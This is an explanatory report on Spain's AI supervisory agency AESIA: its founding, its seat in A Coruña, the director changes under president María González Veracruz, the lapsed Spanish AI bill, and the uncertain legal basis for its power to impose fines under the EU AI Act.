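# María González Veracruz and the launch of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency

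## What is AESIA, and what was in place before González Veracruz took charge?

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is the Spanish state agency that supervises artificial intelligence systems. The government created it by royal decree on 22 August 2023 and placed its seat in A Coruña, a city in Galicia, in north-west Spain. AESIA has its own legal personality and assets and manages its own affairs, but it belongs to the ministry in charge of digital policy. The Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, who ranks below the minister, is automatically the agency's president. María González Veracruz has held that post since 24 September 2024.

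Most of AESIA's work derives from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's AI law, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk: it bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems (such as software that screens job applicants or rates borrowers) and mainly requires transparency from less risky ones. Every member state needs a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act and takes action against those that do not. The Spanish government intended AESIA for this role. La Moncloa's *AESIA*, a June 2024 slide presentation from the prime minister's office, describes the agency as Spain's market surveillance authority and single point of contact with the EU. The extent of its powers to supervise and punish also depends on a Spanish AI bill.

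### From Murcia to the Secretary of State's office

González Veracruz, born in 1979, is a politician of the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE) from Murcia, in the south-east. She sat in the regional assembly from 2007 to 2011 and in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, from 2011 to 2019. She has a degree in biochemistry from the University of Murcia and holds a post as a secondary school teacher of physics and chemistry, according to her official biography in the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *María González Veracruz and Antonio Hernando, new Secretaries of State* (2024).

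González Veracruz became Secretary of State for Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructures through *Real Decreto 832/2022, de 4 de octubre*, published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE, 2022). Two years later the Council of Ministers, the Spanish cabinet, moved her to a post of the same rank in the same ministry, covering digitalisation and AI. It ended her telecommunications appointment with *Real Decreto 983/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (BOE, 2024) and made the new one the same day with *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (BOE, 2024). The new post included the presidency of AESIA, which needed no separate decree. A notice in the BOE (2026) shows that she was still signing resolutions as Secretary of State on 28 April 2026.

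### Two laws and a choice of city

AESIA's legal history starts with Law 22/2021 of 28 December 2021, Spain's national budget for 2022. Its 130th additional provision authorised the government to promote a law creating AESIA. The budget also set aside 5 million euros to start the agency, esmartcity.es (2022) reported.

José Luis Domínguez Álvarez, a researcher in administrative law at the University of Salamanca, criticised AESIA's creation in *Nuevas garantías institucionales frente al avance de la transformación digital* (2022). He saw no reason to create a new body when Spain already had a data protection agency that, though short-staffed, had long experience with algorithms and fundamental rights. He also thought the provision did not belong in a budget law. The Spanish constitution reserves budget laws for revenue and spending, and the Constitutional Court allows other provisions only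 if they relate directly to revenue, spending or the government's economic policy, or help in understanding or carrying out the budget.

His first objection has some force, although the AI Act extends well beyond personal data into areas such as product safety, and a data protection authority would have had to learn much of that from scratch. The second lost most of its practical importance within the year. Under Spain's general law on the public sector, only a law can create a public body of this kind, and the budget had only authorised the government to promote one. Parliament provided the missing legal basis in Law 28/2022 of 21 December 2022, known as the start-up law because it mainly concerns young technology companies. The decree that founded AESIA is based on that law's seventh additional provision.

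By then, the government had already chosen A Coruña as the agency's seat. A decree of March 2022 let Spanish municipalities and regions compete to host new state bodies, and the government could choose the winner before the body existed. The Council of Ministers opened the contest for AESIA on 13 September 2022, in an agreement published in BOE's *Orden PCM/946/2022, de 3 de octubre* (2022). The gazette of 5 October that carried this agreement also carried González Veracruz's unrelated appointment to telecommunications. A Coruña's city council, including both the Socialists and the conservative People's Party, unanimously backed the city's bid on 21 October, according to the certificate of the Ayuntamiento de A Coruña (2022).

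BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022) describes how the government chose the agency's seat. Fourteen bids arrived on time. Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès submitted theirs after the deadline, and both town halls blamed technical faults. The consultative commission running the contest could not rule out such faults, so it admitted both bids, for a total of sixteen. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation assessed all the bids and rated three excellent: A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. On 5 December 2022 the commission recommended A Coruña, and the Council of Ministers agreed the same day.

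The commission gave fairly concrete reasons for its choice. A Coruña had offered a building with five times the minimum space and a package of help for the families of relocating staff. The city also had university research in AI, a good number of AI companies, and air and high-speed rail connections. The Ministerio de Política Territorial's press release, *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022), added the policy of moving state bodies out of the capital and the strength of Galician universities in language processing. It also stressed that the commission had voted unanimously, but the minister for territorial policy chaired the commission and its members represented government ministries, so the vote is weaker evidence of merit than it sounds. The same release promised that the agency would have "autonomy" and "independence", which is in tension with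 reserving its presidency for a member of the government.

### Why Spain did not wait for the AI Act

All this happened while the AI Act was still a proposal. The government's main argument was that Spain needed to prepare. The draft required each member state to select, within three months, a "national supervisory authority" to oversee application of the law, coordinate the work at home and represent the country on a European AI board. The authority would have had duties soon afterwards, and three months would hardly have been enough to set up a new agency with premises, staff and procedures.

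The government had both financial reasons and domestic deadlines for creating the agency. The budget law called for work on it during 2022, and AESIA was part of Spain's recovery plan, the reforms and investments agreed with the European Commission in return for pandemic recovery funds. National pride also played some part. In December 2022, the Ministerio de Política Territorial announced that Spain was becoming the first EU country with an AI supervisory agency. The agency had an address by then, but the government had not yet issued its founding decree.

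That decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), contains the agency's statute, its founding rules. The government put it through an urgent procedure, again citing the coming European obligations. According to the preamble, before AESIA had a law to enforce, it would supervise on a voluntary basis, awarding quality seals to AI systems. It would also publish guides to the future European requirements and run sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies test AI systems against legal requirements before or during their release.

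The government had much more time than it had feared. The final AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, nearly two years after the statute. Spain spent a good part of that head start finding someone to run the agency.

### A board in December, a director in June

The statute appeared in the gazette on 2 September 2023 and took effect the next day. AESIA would begin to operate once its Governing Board (the Consejo Rector) had formed, which had to happen within three months, by 3 December. The board oversees the agency and appoints and removes its director, the full-time executive head. It was to appoint a director at its first session, on a proposal from the president.

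The president at the time was Carme Artigas, a technology executive who had been Secretary of State since 2020. That autumn, Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, and she led the Council's side in the final negotiations on the AI Act. On 13 December, ten days after the deadline, esmartcity.es reported the names of the first board, which Artigas and the ministry had approved. Agustina Piedrabuena, Aleida Alcaide García, Carlos Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez and Carlos Escudero Rivas took the digital ministry's four seats. María del Carmen García Roger represented the finance ministry and María Jesús García Martín the industry ministry. Nuria Oliver, the only outsider, took the seat for an independent expert. She is an AI researcher with a doctorate from MIT and directs the ELLIS Alicante foundation.

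They did not include a director. The board was to meet in the following weeks to decide what the post required and how to fill it, and the agency would invite applications only after that. The statute's plan was hard to combine with an open competition, since the board could not reasonably set the rules and name the winner at its first meeting, so either Artigas would have had to arrive with a candidate already chosen or the date would slip.

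It slipped by more than six months. Artigas announced her resignation on 19 December and left office on 27 December, the date of BOE's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023). The government appointed her successor, María Teresa (Mayte) Ledo, on 9 January 2024 through BOE's *Real Decreto 40/2024, de 9 de enero* (2024). Ledo was an economist who had worked at the bank BBVA and then, as Newsbook (2024) reported, had run the office of the minister for digital transformation, José Luis Escrivá.

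Ledo opened the competition for director on 8 April. It drew 106 applicants from business and academia, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024), and a committee of experts assessed a selection of them and advised her. She proposed Ignasi Belda, a computer engineer with doctorates in AI and in technology law who had headed the Barcelona Science Park and founded a company that developed a device for detecting colorectal polyps. The board approved him on 12 June 2024, and Ledo signed the official notice, BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024).

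Belda was appointed 192 days after the statute's deadline. The vacancy after Artigas left accounts for only 13 of those days and the competition for 65. The longest stretch was the 90 days between Ledo's arrival and the call for applications. The delay probably did little harm to supervision, because the AI Act was not yet in force and gave AESIA nothing binding to enforce. But the agency lost time to prepare, which had been the main reason for founding it early.

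### What Ledo handed over

The handover of the agency's building was also late. The statute names La Terraza, in A Coruña's Méndez Núñez gardens, as the agency's seat, and it required the city to hand the building over when the decree was approved in August 2023. The transfer agreement dates from 18 June 2024, when the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024) announced it.

Two days later the International Advisory Council on AI, a new group of outside advisers, held its first meeting in Madrid. The ministry had set it up partly to advise on starting AESIA's activities, according to *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2024).

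La Moncloa's presentation from the same month listed AESIA's next steps at the end. The agency still had to hire AI specialists and people from other disciplines, select civil servants and contract staff quickly enough to reach a "critical mass", and build relations with the main organisations in Spanish AI. The government also expected it to create a sandbox, evaluate ALIA, the state-backed family of Spanish AI models, and bring in young talent. Ledo had a little over three months left to work on this. The Council of Ministers removed her on 24 September 2024, through BOE's *Real Decreto 982/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024), and appointed González Veracruz the same day, under a new minister, Óscar López.

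González Veracruz therefore inherited the statute and both laws behind it, the seat in A Coruña, the agreement on La Terraza, a Governing Board and a director, who has since left. While she was running telecommunications policy, the minister of the presidency, Félix Bolaños, had signed the orders on the seat and the statute, Artigas had approved the first board, and Ledo had proposed Belda. When she took over, the agency had yet to begin on-site work in A Coruña. That work started on 14 February 2025, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La AESIA comienza su actividad presencial en la ciudad de A Coruña* (2025), in a temporary building because La Terraza still needed renovation.

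## What did González Veracruz do to get the agency running in A Coruña?

González Veracruz's clearest personal contribution to the launch was proposing a change of director. On 18 December 2025 the Governing Board acted on her proposals, releasing Ignasi Belda at his own request and appointing Alberto Gago, who came from an office in her department. Others did much of the remaining work. The city lent the offices, and Belda managed the agency while it grew to about 30 people. But as president, she directs AESIA overall and chairs its board, so she shares responsibility for how quickly it grew.

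### The plan she inherited

AESIA's founding plan, *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación*, dates from August 2024, a month before González Veracruz was appointed. Under the plan, a general secretariat handles staff, premises, budgets and legal work. One department runs sandboxes and promotes innovation, another supervises AI systems and investigates suspected breaches, and a third, the Ideas Lab, organises public debate and education. A national certification centre would check whether high-risk systems meet the AI Act's requirements. AESIA would also set up an AI safety institute to study the technology's risks with similar institutes abroad, and would advise courts in AI disputes when judges asked for help.

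This was an ambitious list for an agency whose first employees had arrived that summer. A June 2024 newspaper article, collected in Universidade da Coruña's *Dossier prensa escrita e dixital CEDI* (2024), had forecast that AESIA would be fully running within two years and would need several times as many staff. González Veracruz took over with about 21 months of that period left.

### Borrowed offices and an occupied building

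AESIA's first employees worked from home until February 2025, when they moved into space lent by the city council on the first floor of the Casa de Veeduría, in the centre of A Coruña. On 14 February the Governing Board met in the city in person for the first time, to review the first months of work and set goals for 2025. Minister Óscar López and González Veracruz visited the offices that day, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital. The ministry's announcement quoted neither of them and attributed no decision about the premises to her. The agency had also just opened its website, nearly a year and a half after its statute took effect.

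AESIA intended to stay in the Casa de Veeduría only until La Terraza, its official seat, was ready. That depended mainly on the city, which had agreed to carry out the building works. López's predecessor, José Luis Escrivá, and the mayor, Inés Rey, had signed the agreement in June 2024. It gave AESIA free use of La Terraza for four years. AESIA would fit out the rooms and handle the utilities. At the time, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital expected the works to start within weeks.

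Eight months later, La Terraza still needed a full refurbishment. The agency was still in its borrowed space on 1 August 2025, when it published a review of its first year under a director (AESIA, 2025). The ministry had not given a cost or completion date for the works when it announced the agreement or the temporary offices.

The public broadcaster RTVE also occupied La Terraza, where it had worked for 40 years. In June 2025 the trade publication Panorama Audiovisual (2025) reported that RTVE would move to a building owned by the postal service. RTVE planned to start work on the new premises in October 2026 and to operate from them in January 2028. The article does not mention AESIA, and the two organisations could share La Terraza, so RTVE's timetable does not prove that the broadcaster delayed the agency's move. But it may limit how much of the building AESIA can use before 2028. If the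 four free years run from the signing of the agreement, they end in June 2028, and AESIA would have the whole building free of charge for only about five months.

AESIA may have moved into part of La Terraza by the autumn of 2026. That September, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026), an article in the Galician technology publication Código Cero, gave the building as the agency's seat. This is weak evidence that staff had moved, because La Terraza has been the official address since the 2023 statute. The wait for a permanent building probably mattered less than the wait for staff, since the agency can do much of its work on documents and software from any office.

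### From the first recruits to a forecast of 55

When Belda took up his post in June 2024, the ministry expected to start selecting the rest of the staff within weeks. The first employees joined that summer. According to AESIA, around 30 people were working in A Coruña by 1 August 2025. In December, AESIA (2025) forecast that the workforce would reach 55 in the first quarter of 2026.

To reach 55 people by the end of March, the agency would have had to add about 25 in eight months. That is a little over three a month, compared with two or three a month in the first year. The forecast was plausible, but it does not show how many people the agency had when Gago took over in January.

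AESIA seeks people from several disciplines through open public selection processes. The founding plan required the agency to draw up a formal list of posts and set rules on pay, incentives, appraisal and careers. AESIA therefore had to build its personnel system while hiring, which probably slowed it down.

Some recruits also have to move to Galicia. In its bid for the agency, A Coruña had promised a municipal welcome office and help with housing, health care, schooling and family life. The city confirmed these promises in June 2024 and committed to signing an agreement every year to pay for them. Concello da Coruña's *Convenio entre el Ayuntamiento de A Coruña y la Agencia Española* (2026), a draft dated 5 August 2026, sets that year's grant for relocated staff and their families at 10,000 euros.

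Divided equally among 55 employees, that sum would come to about 180 euros each, although only those who had moved would qualify. The money is unlikely to persuade a specialist to change cities, so the city would have to rely mostly on its other forms of help.

The draft names Rey and González Veracruz as the signatories, with González Veracruz signing for AESIA as its president. It leaves the signature date blank but covers spending from January. AESIA had submitted its paperwork on 19 June. Once both had signed, the city would pay the full grant in advance, and the agency would later have to account for how it had spent the money.

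### Belda leaves and Gago takes over

Belda left after less than 19 months, although the founding plan set the director's term at five years. According to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026), the board members present voted unanimously to end his appointment "a petición propia" (at his own request) from 6 January 2026. They acted on a proposal from González Veracruz, who signed the notice.

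She signed a separate notice on Gago's appointment the same day, and the BOE published it on 7 January, a day after the notice on Belda. It contains the board's decision, again unanimous and on her proposal, to appoint Gago from 7 January. The board took both votes at its meeting of 18 December.

Her proposal and Belda's request are compatible, because a director who wants to leave still needs a formal decision from the board, and the president can put that decision to a vote. But "at his own request" is a common phrase in Spanish official notices and doesn't indicate why he wanted to go.

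AESIA and the ministry announced the change on 19 December as the start of a new phase for the agency, without mentioning his request. *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025) calls Belda the "architect of the launch of AESIA". Both announcements credit him with setting up the agency in A Coruña, taking part in European AI policy and opening a channel for public enquiries. Neither includes a statement from González Veracruz, so the published reasons for the change are those of the two institutions.

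They justified the choice of Gago mainly by his experience. He had studied translation, European law, data protection and international relations, and had spent eight years at the European Commission working on health policy and EU data laws. He then advised the Secretary of State's office for four years, where he worked on the sandbox and on setting up AESIA, and took part in the AI Act negotiations during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU.

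Gago then headed the office's unit for the Spain Digital 2030 strategy and international affairs. There he worked on the national strategy on quantum technologies and the creation of a United Nations AI governance laboratory in Valencia, and represented Spain at the UN, the OECD and the G20. AESIA and the ministry said his practical, diplomatic and regulatory experience would help him turn the agency into a tool for supporting citizens and raise its international standing.

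Belda, an engineer and entrepreneur, ran the agency when it most needed staff and premises. Gago's background fits the work ahead, since he had taken part in negotiating the law that AESIA would have to apply and knew the European institutions well. But the announcements don't compare him with other candidates or mention a call for applications, whereas Mayte Ledo had held an open competition in 2024.

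The agency had waited a long time for its first director, but the second was in place the day after Belda left.

Speaking for the agency in September 2026, Gago rejected the idea that AI was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility, as Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026) reported.

### Sandbox, advice and work abroad

AESIA played a supporting part in Spain's first AI sandbox. The government had originally expected the agency to create one, but the Secretary of State's office led the project and AESIA, in its own word, "collaborated". The idea of a sandbox predated González Veracruz's term. Gago had helped design and run this one, so he brought direct experience of it when he moved to the agency.

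The agency has also produced guides to complying with the AI Act, as promised in the statute's preamble. Under the founding plan, the Ideas Lab and the department responsible for sandboxes were to produce practical guides together.

Any person or company can send AESIA individual questions through its Citizen Mailbox. The agency had launched the service by August 2025 and had received more than 500 enquiries by December. That figure is a better measure of public demand for advice than of the agency's work, because it counts only the questions received.

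AESIA also reported that it took part in more than a hundred events in its first year and achieved over 12,000 "impacts", a term it did not define. Judging by the number of events, the agency put a lot of effort into explaining the new law before it had many staff to enforce it.

Much of AESIA's early work was in Brussels. According to the agency, it helped Spain take part in about 20 EU working groups on the AI Act, and Spain sent the maximum number of participants allowed. The groups covered subjects such as AI in health care and good practice for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Taking part gave Spain a say in how the EU would apply the law and early knowledge of what was coming. It must also have taken a good deal of time from an agency of about 30 people, even if other Spanish officials filled some of the places.

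In September 2026 AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña and shared its technical knowledge, regulatory approach and practical experience with them. The visits were part of a project supported by the European Commission's Technical Support Instrument, which helps member states carry out reforms. esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026), which relied on the agency's own account, reported more than 300 applications from member states.

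The Commission chose the project from a large field, which suggests that it saw value in the project. The choice is weaker evidence that the Spanish model works, because the project aims to improve how all three countries, including Spain, apply the AI Act.

Gago met the rector of the University of A Coruña on 28 September 2026 to plan joint projects on AI literacy, specialised training and safe use of the technology. He said the agency owed the university a "profound debt of gratitude" for helping to bring it to the city, according to Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026). Two of the university's researchers, Amparo Alonso and Verónica Bolón, are on the Ideas Lab's panel of 27 specialists.

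The panel's members work unpaid and come from fields including AI, law, education, philosophy and labour relations, according to La Voz de Galicia's *La Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial se acerca a Lugo* (2026). The Ideas Lab scheduled a public session in Lugo, another Galician city, for 6 November 2026. The agency wanted to reach people with no special knowledge of AI, explain the basics and how to recognise fake content, and hear their concerns. It promised to include their views in reports that would propose public policies and changes to the law.

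## What may AESIA supervise and punish, and how has she described its tasks?

AESIA's mandate includes inspection and punishment, but in December 2026 the agency almost certainly cannot fine a company for breaking the AI Act. Spanish law requires an act of parliament to define the offences and penalties, and the bill that would have done so lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October. The ministry, the agency and its director have put much of their emphasis on helping companies adopt AI safely. The main ministry and agency texts on these tasks include no quotes from González Veracruz, so they don't show how she would weigh help against punishment.

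### One enforcement power among twelve

Under Article 4 of its statute, in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), AESIA supervises AI systems, advises and trains public and private bodies, and carries out the inspections, checks and sanctions that European law assigns to it. Its purpose is to eliminate or reduce risks to people's integrity, privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights.

The same article preserves the powers of older authorities, so AESIA has to share two fields in which a faulty system can do serious harm. The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their role in medicines, medical devices and the evaluation of new technologies for the national health system. The labour ministry and the Labour Inspectorate keep theirs in employment relations.

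Article 10 lists twelve competences. Ten concern promotion, testing, advice or training. They include sandboxes, a voluntary certification scheme for private companies, support for energy-efficient AI, work against gender and ethnic bias, and partnerships with business. One covers supervision and, where appropriate, sanctions under European rules. The last covers any functions that later laws might add. Although the power to take a product off the market can matter more than ten promotional tasks, the balance of the list suggests that the government wanted AESIA to develop the Spanish AI sector as well as inspect it.

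The government had designed AESIA to be the "national supervisory authority" of the draft AI Act, but the final Act has no body of that name. The final Act follows the EU's product safety rules, under which several authorities can each supervise their own sector. A country needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. One of the market surveillance authorities also serves as the single point of contact. Spain could therefore divide among other bodies much of the central role that the statute had prepared AESIA to take.

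### Inspections, orders and fines under the AI Act

A market surveillance authority may act on a complaint, a report of a serious incident or its own suspicion. It can demand a company's technical documentation and, where necessary, the data used to train and test a high-risk system. It can ask for source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has exhausted other ways of testing. EU product safety rules also allow unannounced visits.

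If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and must then inform the Commission and the other member states.

Article 99 of the Act sets three ceilings for fines:

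- 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices;
- 15 million euros or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency rules;
- 7.5 million euros or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The higher figure in each pair applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The Commission, rather than any national authority, supervises general-purpose models. AESIA can therefore supervise a recruitment tool built on a large language model, but not the model itself.

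The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the general rules on penalties in August 2025. Transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, with fines of 15 million euros for systems that break them, according to Público's *Claves de las nuevas normas de transparencia que exige la UE* (2026).

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them. According to *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026), the delay affects protection against AI tools used in employment and migration. *'Deepfakes' sexuales, pornografia infantil o filtrar currículos* (elDiario.es, 2026) described a timetable running to 2028. This is consistent with the Commission's original proposal, which set final starting dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

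### The bill that would have divided the work

The Spanish AI bill moved slowly despite its urgent procedure. The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025 (esmartcity.es, 2025) and the final version more than 14 months later, on 26 May 2026. On 8 June, the governing bureau of the Congress of Deputies sent it to the committee on economy, trade and digital transformation. Members had until 30 June to propose amendments.

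Article 5 of the text, in Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), divided market surveillance by field:

| Authority | Main areas under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Bans on harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in education; high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; transparency duties |
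| Data protection authorities | Bans on scraping faces to build databases and on sorting people by sensitive traits such as race; most biometric identification; migration, asylum and border control |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Bans on predicting crime from a person's profile and on most live biometric identification by police; high-risk systems in policing and the courts |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise |
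| Directorate-General for Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices |

The government justified this arrangement mainly on grounds of expertise, but also cited the stricter independence that the Act requires in policing, border control and justice. The arrangement made supervision more complex, because a bank, its recruitment software and its face-recognition entry system could fall under three different authorities.

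To reduce that problem, the bill would make AESIA the single point of contact. Anyone could complain to AESIA about any AI system, but would not become a party to the case by doing so. The agency would publish the penalties that all the authorities imposed, and run the national sandbox that the AI Act requires. It would also take over from any product regulator that reported a lack of staff, money or technical means. An authority whose decision affected another's field would have to ask the other authority for a report, due within ten working days.

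AESIA would also have handled new bans until the cabinet, on a proposal from the Secretary of State's office, chose an authority for them. The EU agreed on 7 May 2026 to add two such bans, including one on systems that generate sexual deepfakes. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital credited the initiative to Spain, with French support, in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). The initiative followed a scandal over nude images of women and minors made with Grok, the assistant on the social network X.

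The bill would have kept part of the new system inside González Veracruz's own department by naming its Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence as the notifying authority for stand-alone high-risk systems. The directorate was already responsible for drafting AI rules.

The penalties followed the AI Act's ceilings but were divided into the three classes that Spanish law uses. Very serious offences, which included prohibited practices and a provider's failure to report a serious incident, carried fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. Serious offences covered most breaches of the high-risk rules, the more important transparency failures and giving misleading information to an authority. Minor offences, such as an incomplete reply to an information request, carried fines of up to 500,000 euros or 0.5%. Companies could reduce a fine by paying early or correcting the fault.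 Public bodies would receive warnings and orders to correct their systems.

Besides imposing fines, authorities could have banned or disconnected a system that posed an unacceptable risk, and provisionally restricted or withdrawn one. When the first draft appeared in 2025, the ministry presented provisional withdrawal after a serious incident as a new digital right.

ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the bill worried the top data protection authority, who warned that society had to be vigilant.

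Parliament never voted on the final text. Royal Decree 806/2026 dissolved both chambers and called a general election for 29 November (Feito Iglesias, *Disolución de las Cortes*, 2026). Caballero's *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (2026) lists AI regulation among the measures that fell as a result. More than 300 proposals lapsed in all, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen con el fin* (2026), and parliament can consider them again only if someone reintroduces them and the procedure restarts. The AI bill was for an organic law, a category the Spanish constitution reserves for subjects such as fundamental rights. A new bill of the same kind would need an absolute majority in the Congress of Deputies.

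### Can AESIA impose fines of up to 35 million euros?

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that AESIA had held "plena potestad" (full power) to impose such fines since August 2025. The date and amount match the AI Act, whose general penalty rules began to apply that August. AESIA's *Información Institucional*, an undated summary of its work, also lists sanctions among the agency's functions. The claim therefore has some basis, but it doesn't account for Spanish law.

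The AI Act sets maximum fines and requires member states to make the detailed penalty rules. In Spain, Law 40/2015 on the public sector requires those rules to have the rank of a law. The ministry explained in May 2026 that such a law must set out the offences, penalties and procedure. The bill's preamble also stated that only a law could assign the power to punish. AESIA's statute doesn't meet this test because it is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. It also defines no offences of its own and refers to European rules for sanctions.

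It is wrong to say that AESIA has "full power", and any fine it imposed under the AI Act would be easy to challenge on appeal. The agency would have no Spanish rules dividing the offences into classes or deciding which authority punishes which breach. It would also have to defend the fine after the government had told parliament that a law was indispensable. AESIA could argue that the AI Act is enough, because the Act applies directly in Spain, describes what companies must not do and caps the fines, while the statute names AESIA as the authority responsible for supervision and sanctions. A court might find some merit in this, particularly for the outright bans, which are fairly specific.

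Spain's formal designation of AESIA is also incomplete. The government had long called the agency Spain's market surveillance authority, but the bill was meant to fulfil the AI Act's duty to designate national authorities, and it was still a draft on the deadline, 2 August 2025. The bill's lapse leaves AESIA with a general mandate and no law dividing responsibilities between it and the data protection agency.

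Orders to correct or withdraw a dangerous system probably have a stronger legal basis than fines, because they are meant to protect people rather than punish a company. The bill's preamble made the same distinction and noted that provisional measures do not always require a prior offence. A company could still challenge AESIA's authority to issue such an order.

The ministry cited no investigation or fine by AESIA when it argued for the new penalties in May 2026. That is weak evidence that there had been none, since authorities often keep open investigations confidential.

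### What AESIA could do about a CV-screening system

Suppose a company with 200 employees and an annual turnover of 40 million euros sells software in Spain that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The AI Act classes this as a high-risk use. The company will eventually have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The lapsed bill would have made AESIA the authority in charge.

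In December 2026 those duties do not yet apply. If the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, AESIA can advise the company, refer it to the compliance guides and ask it to explain how the system works. But it cannot punish the company for lacking documentation that the law does not yet require. The European delay would have prevented such a penalty even if parliament had passed the bill in the summer.

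Other functions could bring the software under rules already in force. If it includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, they must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. If it infers emotions from their faces or voices, it may fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Commission reads as covering recruitment. AESIA would then have good reason to request documents and tell the company to remove the function. The company could challenge AESIA's authority to issue a formal order. If fined, it could raise the stronger objection that Spain has no law on penalties.

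The company's size would also affect the maximum fine. The ceilings for a banned practice are 35 million euros and 7% of turnover, and a medium-sized company faces the lower of the two, which here is 7%, or 2.8 million euros. For a breach of the high-risk rules, once they apply, the limit would be 3% of turnover, or 1.2 million euros.

A rejected applicant would probably do better for now to approach a different authority, under laws that don't depend on the AI bill. The data protection agency can examine how the company and the employer use personal data, and the Labour Inspectorate can enforce employment law. Law 12/2021 also gives workers' representatives the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect access to jobs.

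### Supervisor and adviser

Óscar López, the minister, presented the final bill in May 2026 as proof that regulation and innovation do not compete. He called the debate over AI "civilisational" and described Spain as a world leader in both adopting and regulating the technology. La Moncloa's slides for the presentation, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), listed Spain as the first European country with an AI supervisory agency, AESIA, under a heading about innovation compatible with regulation.

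The ministry gave more specific examples of the dangers, including a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to draw gambling addicts to a betting site and a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges. Others were software that infers political or sexual orientation from photographs, and scoring systems that deny people loans or subsidies because of their social behaviour. Under the bill, AESIA would have policed all of these except the photograph software, which would have fallen to the data protection authorities.

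These are the ministry's examples, and the press release quotes only López. González Veracruz ran the department responsible for drafting AI rules and presided over the agency that would have enforced many of them, so the bill was part of the policy she had to carry out. But her roles do not establish which risks she considered most urgent, whether she preferred advice or fines, or whether her emphasis changed after September 2024.

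AESIA's own summary of its tasks closely follows the statute. It lists supervision alongside advice, awareness and training, and includes risks to safety, privacy, health, equal treatment and fundamental rights. AESIA also promises to show the opportunities of AI as well as its dangers. The summary describes sanctions as a function in the AI Act and does not mention the missing Spanish law.

Alberto Gago has given the fullest recent account of AESIA's work. On 20 October 2026, a month after calling for more transparency and responsibility, he told a Galician business club that regulation should become "a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation", according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026). He said AESIA supervises companies and also supports and guides them.

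The two statements are compatible, and the change of tone may reflect the audience more than policy. Gago mostly told the business club about the agency's help: 16 practical guides from the sandbox, more than 500 activities teaching people about AI, and over 1,200 enquiries answered, more than twice the figure the agency gave in December 2025. He said the sandbox had ended without incident and showed that innovation could coexist with fundamental rights. This is a limited test, because the companies most inclined to break the rules are unlikely to volunteer for a supervised programme.

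He also said the agency had 50 staff, still fewer than it had forecast for the first quarter of the year. Under the bill, a team of this size would have had to cover everything from school software to critical infrastructure, while also handling complaints for every other authority.

Gago's emphasis on support fits most of the competences in the statute and the work AESIA can do without a penalties law. It fits the AI Act less well, because authorities under the Act are also meant to order changes and punish companies that refuse. Advice may be enough for a company that wants to comply, but one that ignores AESIA has little reason to fear a fine until parliament passes a new law.

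## How independent is AESIA of the government she serves in?

AESIA manages its own affairs, but it is not independent of the government. González Veracruz is its president, and she and her ministry's representatives hold a majority on its board. This arrangement may still comply with the AI Act, whose general rule on independence concerns how an authority uses its powers and does not specify who may lead it.

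### What the statute protects

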